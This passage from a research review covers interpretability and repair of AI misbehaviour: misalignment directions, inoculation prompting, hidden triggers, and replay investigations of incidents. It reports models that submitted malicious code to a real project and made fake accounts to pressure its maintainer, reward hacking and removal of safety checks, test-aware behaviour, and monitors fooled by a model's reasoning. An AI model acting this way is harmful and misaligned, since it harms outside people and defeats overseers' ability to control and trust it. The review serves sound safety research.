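Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, without a sparse autoencoder, to find a direction for misalignment. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Soligo's team took a misaligned model's average activity during its misaligned answers and subtracted its average activity during its aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from many different misaligned models, not only the one it came from, made them better aligned. The same procedure gave separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

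An explanation based on one direction and an explanation based on ten features can both be correct. Suppose half of the misaligned answers are toxic, which shifts the model's activity by (2, 0), and half are sarcastic, which shifts it by (0, 2). The average shift is (1, 1). Adding this average shift will produce some of each behaviour, and removing it will weaken both, although neither behaviour's own shift points in exactly that direction.

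Unlike a feed-forward module, a direction is a part with no weights of its own for an engineer to delete or swap. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, heads and neurons in many layers can write along a direction, and any later layer can read from it. In Simon's building, a module would be a room, and a direction would be more like a pipe running through all the rooms.

To remove a direction *d* of length 1 from an activity vector *h*, researchers calculate

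*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

If *h* is (5, 0) and *d* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *d* is 3, and removing *d* from *h* leaves (3.2, −2.4). Both numbers change, even though the second was 0. To make the removal permanent, an engineer would have to change every matrix that writes to the stream. Finding the direction therefore shows what to look for in the model's activity, but not which weights put it there.

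Removing a direction also affects anything that partly overlaps with it, and the ten persona features overlap with one another more than randomly chosen features do. This side effect may be welcome if all ten are unwanted, but some of them respond to conflict in fiction or to scathing reviews, and a model needs those to write a convincing villain. Unlike most of the components in the earlier cases, the toxic persona has a function that researchers can describe on its own, without mentioning insecure code. Fine-tuning made the model use this feature in the wrong place, but the feature itself is not faulty.

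### Repair with a few good examples

Developers can repair this failure without knowing any of that. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, using about 120 examples, the misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

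The choice of examples mattered more for the original fault, writing insecure code. The model trained on secure code ended up less likely to do this than the one trained on health advice. The health advice seems to have suppressed the wider misbehaviour while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

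Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, directly compared further training with an internal repair. They first fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that handles pictures and text, on 1,500 examples in which the assistant responds to photographs of faces with racial stereotypes, then asked it about 250 unrelated pictures. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

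For the internal repair, they calculated the average difference in one layer's activity between the fine-tuned model and the original:

*c* = average of (*h*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>)

They then subtracted *αc* from that layer's activity whenever the model ran, with *α* setting the strength. For the other repair, they trained the model on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different subject, because a developer might not know the subject of the bad data.

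| Version of the model | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 1.4 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 70.7 |
| Steered at layer 20, *α* = 1.1 | 55.3 |
| Steered at layer 20, *α* = 1.7 | 50.4 |
| Steered at layer 25, *α* = 1.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained further on harmless examples | 40.8 |

Neither repair came close to matching the original model, but further training did better than the best steering. Steering was also more sensitive to its settings. At layer 25, raising the strength from 1.1 to 1.7 undid nearly all of the improvement, probably because the answers were becoming less coherent.

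The comparison isn't quite a fair test of location. Gulati and Raval found that ten directions capture 60% to 70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activity on misaligned answers, but the repair subtracts only one vector. That vector also includes every average change the fine-tuning made, harmful or not. The repair acts at a single layer, so with *α* at 1, that layer's average activity would match the original model's on the prompts used to compute *c*, but the altered weights in all the later layers would remain. A more careful internal repair might do better, but it would be much harder to produce than 2,000 harmless examples on the wrong subject.

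Intervening during fine-tuning provides better evidence for the value of locating a failure inside the model. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes chosen directions from the model's activations during training, so the model must learn the task without them. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion weights. But it requires training a sparse autoencoder for each model, interpreting its features and picking out the unwanted ones. The paper instead recommends stopping fine-tuning early, which requires no change to the data and no access to the weights.

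Repairing emergent misalignment therefore did not require locating its cause, at least when misalignment is measured with the usual questions. Premise 2 does not hold here, even though the misalignment has an unusually well-described internal cause.

### Inoculation prompting

Another repair, inoculation prompting, changes what the bad examples seem to mean. Developers add an instruction to the training data that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" for insecure code, and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training should be less likely to make the model evil in general. The request for teaching material in Betley's control dataset works for much the same reason. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that inoculation prompting lowered emergent misalignment on GPT-4.1-mini from about 20%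 to about 3%.

As a side effect, the instruction can come to trigger misbehaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the sentence about an evil assistant. The model then misbehaved when instructed to be "maximally truth-seeking" or a "direct, honest assistant". The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

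In a stranger example, a dataset of 90 questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, teaches GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler. The questions all have the same unusual formatting. When Dubiński and colleagues used that formatting to ask for the model's name, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Four then never called themselves Hitler, and three did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. The rate was also substantial with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to it brought the Hitler persona back. The effect therefore depends heavily on wording, in ways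 nobody can yet predict.

The problem shrinks when a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. The prompt later produced misalignment in about 22% of responses to unrelated questions when another model had written the training answers, and in about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, prompts that merely resembled the original no longer had any effect. This result is relevant to reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own output and where Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its commercial models.

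### Whether the repairs last

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repaired model stays repaired. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the results looked good. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

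The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment also largely disappeared. They used only one model family, and their result doesn't contradict the repair of GPT-4o, which used different data. But it shows that a model can appear to have learned good behaviour when part of what it learned is a style of answering.

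A repair can also pass the usual tests and fail elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues asked repaired models the standard questions twice, once unchanged and once with a cue from the bad training data added. For insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Repair | Model | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diluting the data to 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
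| Diluting the data to 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| Presenting the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1% |

Further training worked much better than dilution. It left a rate of 0.41% with the cue, which is small but still ten times the rate without the cue, and that matters for a model with millions of users. The repaired model also did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, while the unrepaired models in Betley's study had dropped to 47.4%. The teaching-material result revises the original findings, since Betley's control had looked harmless. In GPT-4o it was still nearly harmless, with 0.3% misaligned answers.

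The cue that triggers misbehaviour need not involve code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisonous fish recipes mixed with four times as many wholesome recipes for other dishes. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the prompt said the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The wholesome recipes had taught the model to confine its misbehaviour to contexts involving fish.

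Adding good data can increase misalignment. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, with an inoculation prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. The misalignment rate stayed at about 7%, close to the rate before fine-tuning. When they mixed in four times as many honest examples with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the inoculation prompt but didn't change under the normal one.

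They explain this with a simple regression, which a toy version makes clear. Suppose the model predicts how badly to behave from two things, whether it is doing a programming task and whether the inoculation prompt is present:

badness = *w*<sub>task</sub> × task + *w*<sub>prompt</sub> × prompt

In the bad examples, the task and prompt variables are both always 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 will fit. If training favours the task, with *w*<sub>task</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>prompt</sub> = 0, the model will behave normally on other questions, whatever the prompt. The honest examples have the task but not the prompt, and their badness is 0. Adding them leaves *w*<sub>task</sub> = 0 and *w*<sub>prompt</sub> = 1 as the only fit, and the prompt then brings out bad behaviour on any question.

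So a developer can't judge a batch of training data by testing it alone. Filtering out the bad examples still prevents the problem, if the developer can recognise them all. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared on the usual questions once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on only 5% insecure code misbehaved when they asked it for Python strings.

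### Warning signs inside the model

Looking inside the model helps most when misbehaviour appears only with a cue that nobody has thought of, because testing will miss it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The later results with Python strings make it less likely that this was a false alarm, though those models were trained on a different mixture of data.

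The toxic persona feature was a similar warning sign in a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, it scored 0% on the misalignment questions, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive about tools it didn't have and more likely to remove safety checks.

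These warnings depended on a feature that the researchers had found by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. A developer facing a new kind of misbehaviour wouldn't know which of 2.1 million features to watch. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by ranking the features using only the fine-tuning data, not questions about misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. The researchers didn't show that such a ranking would also identify which features cause the misbehaviour.

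Not every internal sign is reliable. Earlier work reported that the weights added in fine-tuning abruptly change direction around when misalignment begins. Rao and colleagues saw this change in the first round of bad advice but not in the later rounds, and across their experiments it didn't consistently match the model's behaviour.

To trace the problem further back, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for those most closely connected with the features that cause misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. This supports the idea that the characters come from ordinary human writing. It doesn't offer much of a fix, since a developer would hardly want to remove every villain from the training text.

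Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviour without a sparse autoencoder. As in their work on unlearning, they compared each altered model with the original neuron by neuron. They used open models in which researchers had deliberately induced emergent misalignment, backdoors or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. This agrees with the persona account, although it comes from a different way of dividing the model. It also makes auditing easier, because a description of what a neuron did in the original model is still a useful guide after fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and some of the methods used only the weights, so the auditor didn't have to guess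 the cue first. The auditor still has to work out what behaviour a suspicious neuron might produce and then try to provoke it.

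## Investigating real incidents by replaying them

Researchers caused most of the failures described so far by damaging a model, planting information in it or training it on bad examples, so they knew roughly what they were looking for. When a commercial model misbehaves unexpectedly, investigators start with little more than a transcript of what it wrote and did.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to break into a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and ran the model without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

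This happened in more than one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs and lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

### Replaying the run with different information

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". This suggests the model may have made a fairly innocent mistake, taking a real maintainer for a character in the exercise. If so, correct information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident.

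1. Stop the transcript just before the model submits the malicious code, and condense everything so far into a summary. Models often work from such summaries in long tasks, because the full record becomes too long for them to read.
2. Remove wording that wrongly describes real people as simulated. Then add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer is a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model is on the real internet.
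3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a second model invents the result of each action so that nothing reaches the internet.
4. Record whether the model continues the attack, and compare the rates for different amounts of added information.

A replay resembles activation patching, but it changes the circumstances described to the model instead of a component's activity. The researchers ran each model 25 times with each of nine numbers of additions, from 0 to 16, and counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They averaged over random selections of additions, so the results measure the effect of adding more information rather than the effect of any particular statement.

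The extra information changed what Mythos 5 said. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it went on attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 additions it continued in all 25 runs. This makes the innocent explanation very hard to believe, but 25 runs are too few to show that the model would never stop. A model that attacks 89% of the time would still attack in all 25 runs about 5% of the time.

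Facts that made the attack plainly wrong had not stopped it, but adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" mostly did. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Developers could put such prohibitions in every task, but they would have to foresee each harmful action a model might take.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They found the same gap between answers and actions in Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the gap depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

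### Arguments that the target was simulated

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. It also argued that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must belong to an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such instructions in their projects. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

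All the model's invalid arguments supported the conclusion that it was in a simulation, where carrying on would have been acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The pattern is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real and people easily overlook bad arguments for a true conclusion. A model that was simply too quick to suspect simulations would also make the same errors. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a case in which believing in a simulation would prevent the model from completing its task.

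### A hundred other exercises

A replay starts from one transcript, so it can't show how common the failure is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a stated target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked for the main reason it gave when it held back.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
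| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. If practical obstacles held it back, it might attack where attacking is easier.

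Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

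In 89% of runs, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly identified the results of its actions as fabricated. Its 32% result may therefore overstate what it would do to real people, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Replays only work if the model treats the imitation as real, which may become harder to achieve as models improve.

### Three incidents with different conditions

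In September 2026, Anthropic published a similar assessment of four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth and found that different changes stopped the attacks.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% after the researchers added a record showing an established business. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases the model only read from the system without changing anything. A forceful instruction from the operator reduced the rate to 0%.

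An internal research model responded only weakly to evidence that its target was real. When researchers replayed the incident from the point where the model had originally recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again in 5.5% of replays. The rate was 0% when they substituted a fictitious company, and 100% when they inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real.

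Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In replays of the step where it committed to this plan, the model wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time without evidence that the internet was real, and 88% of the time with it. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. One line explicitly stating that the target was a live public system stopped the model from following the plan in every replay, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

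These results help an engineer choose a repair. Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission, and better information about what was real would have helped little. Anthropic learned this without finding a single component responsible for the attacks.

The Mythos 5 result seems to conflict with AISI's, since one plain statement succeeded where 16 pieces of information failed. Timing may partly explain this. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A fact in a summary could lose its influence in the same way over 50 turns. But the incidents and scoring also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation on AISI's transcript.

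### From conditions to causes

Replaying an incident shows the conditions under which a model fails, but not which part of the model is responsible. Even the list of conditions is incomplete, because investigators can only test changes they think of.

Another Anthropic experiment narrows down the cause a little. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for about 1%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the long task stopped it. The experiment doesn't show which attention heads, neurons or directions were involved.

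Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with two tools. The first, a natural language autoencoder, translates activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, this description contained a signal that the environment was real. The second, the template lens, measures how closely activity resembles the average activity that precedes a given word. Anthropic used it to find traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences describing a simulation, compared with 8.2% in a control.

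These findings hint that the model was less certain than it claimed, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive. The autoencoder's translations can contain made-up details, and the lens gives only a score for a single word. As with a successful probe, even an accurate translation would show only that the information was present. Locating the failure would require ablation or patching, but Anthropic only read the model's activity.

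The search for a cause in the training data was also inconclusive. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused bad behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and in some of those tasks a flaw made the intended solution impossible. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few per cent of episodes. They did not become more common during training, although one would expect them to if training had rewarded them.

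One comparison suggests that training matters. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of another known attack, none of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit graders did so in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can produce a similar failure, but not that it caused this one.

### Repairs without a location

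Anthropic's newer models appear to have improved without anyone locating the fault. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rates are much higher than those AISI found, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke misbehaviour.

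Anthropic suspects that changes to its training reduced the biased reasoning, and found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a separate test. As with emergent misalignment, training seems able to reduce the failure even when no one knows where in the model it is located. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell by comparing them what else that training changed.

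Developers can also block a model's actions without changing the model. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. Monitoring is less certain to work. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about half.

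### Searching for a planted objective

After a real incident, investigators can't check their explanation against a known answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created a case with a known answer. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that rate answers during training, even by exploiting their flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

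Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but the successful teams had both weights and data, so the game doesn't show how much studying the model's internals helped. The teams also didn't have to repair the model. A feature can lead an investigator to the right explanation even if nobody can remove it cleanly.

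*AuditBench* (2026) compares the tools more systematically, using 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside a model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that needed only the model's answers, especially those that used other models to generate a wide range of prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the investigator reach the right answer. Behaviour learned from example conversations was harder to uncover than behaviour learned from documents describing it.

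## The dispute over whether neurons are the parts

The researchers in the cases so far divided their models in different ways. Some edited single weight matrices, others switched off attention heads or rows of weights, and the OpenAI team searched through the features of a sparse autoencoder. To test premise 2, the claim that engineers can confine a repair only to a separable part, we have to say what counts as a part. Most of the field gave up on the oldest candidate, the neuron, in the early 2020s, but several research groups argued in 2026 that this was a mistake.

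### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons fell out of favour because many respond to seemingly unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It can assign each feature one of three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

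| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Dot product with 1 | With 2 | With 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the later layer recovers it exactly, because the two negative numbers count as zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active, they interfere and each appears at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together. Schemes with more features per neuron can also produce false readings. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, two neurons represent five concepts, and activating "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

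Superposition makes it harder to repair a failure without damaging other features. The first neuron in the table responds to all three features, so switching it off to remove feature 1 also lowers the reading for feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. The damage is usually smaller in a real model, which has many more dimensions. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-number residual stream typically overlap by about 0.04. But thousands of small overlaps can add up, as they did when researchers made thousands of edits to facts.

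A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two features lie along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in the space of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. An engineer could remove one feature without affecting the other by removing its direction, but not by switching off a neuron.

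### Sparse autoencoders and their weaknesses

If a network does use superposition, researchers have to find the directions before they can study the features. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. It turns an activity vector *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, then tries to rebuild *h* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>in</sub>*h* + *b*), *ĥ* = *W*<sub>out</sub>*f* + *c*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

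|*h* − *ĥ*|<sup>2</sup> + *λ* × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second favours descriptions that use few features, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would find the three directions and describe each feature with one number, whereas describing feature 2 or feature 3 by its neurons takes two.

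Sharkey and colleagues review the weaknesses of this approach in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The rebuilt vector leaves out a lot of information the model uses. When researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The cause of a failure could be in what the autoencoder left out. The list of features also depends on choices unrelated to the model. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, and training it on different text can give different features.

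The method also assumes that a model's activity is a sum of separate concepts, which may be false. A model might represent an elephant as something large, grey and alive, without a separate term for "elephant". A later layer could still recognise elephants from that combination. An autoencoder with an elephant feature would count the same information twice, or leave out the attributes the model uses.

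A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity, not the weights that produce it, and this is its most serious limitation for repairs. The toxic persona feature had the same limitation.

### The case for neurons

A neuron has its own weights, and researchers don't have to train a second network to find it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, contrary to the old objection that explanations in terms of neurons would need far too many of them. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

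The broader case came from two publications by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and so benefits if networks are easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

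He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of those in the improved version's. This held for versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars where a larger network had one for each of many kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of space will combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

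Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to neurons that grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in many recent models multiply two weighted sums, so their activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But he warns that the new percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers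 a single job. Better tools and newer models may both have contributed to the improvement. A person looking for a common theme will also often find one.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic measurements in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested three things in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

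1. To see how many neurons matter at once, they kept only the strongest neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
2. To see how many jobs a neuron has, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
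3. To see whether people could describe these jobs, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Predictions of a neuron's strong activations, token by token, made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

The 95% figure comes from an easy test, because the alternative was random text. A description of just "Colorado" would tell a passage about Denver from a random one, but might fail on a passage about Utah. The simulation test is harder and more relevant, since it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model needs from the neuron. But the simulation test covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found easier to describe and more important to the model.

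### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method. In Part 1 of their work on neurons, they looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activity, so its output may have one clear meaning even if its inputs look like a mixture. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron helps the model write "John". An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

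Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to relate neurons in different layers. The difficulty of doing so had been another objection to using neurons as the parts.

To interpret the outputs, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in a middle layer will affect the words the model produces. The estimate is an average over many positions in text. According to an October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, some of these positions add a lot of noise, and a newer version of the lens is more reliable. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on the quality of the lens, which could miss a second concept.

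Facts were spread across neurons, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to that fact. This suggests how a model can store more facts than it has neurons without superposition, since each fact can use a different combination of neurons. A hundred neurons, for example, form 161,700 groups of three.

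### Criticisms of the case for neurons

The most detailed published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), tests whether neurons are as sparse as Tigges and colleagues suggest. The researchers point out that the pruning figures come from a single model. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on every token. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

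| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A full explanation of one token in the largest model could therefore involve 286,000 neurons. This is a serious problem for a complete account of a model, but it doesn't show that the neurons are unclear, because each one could still be simple. An engineer investigating one failure may need only the few neurons that distinguish it from correct behaviour. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

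The 92.2% figure also excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. Counting them raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, though ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12%.

Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't tested this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

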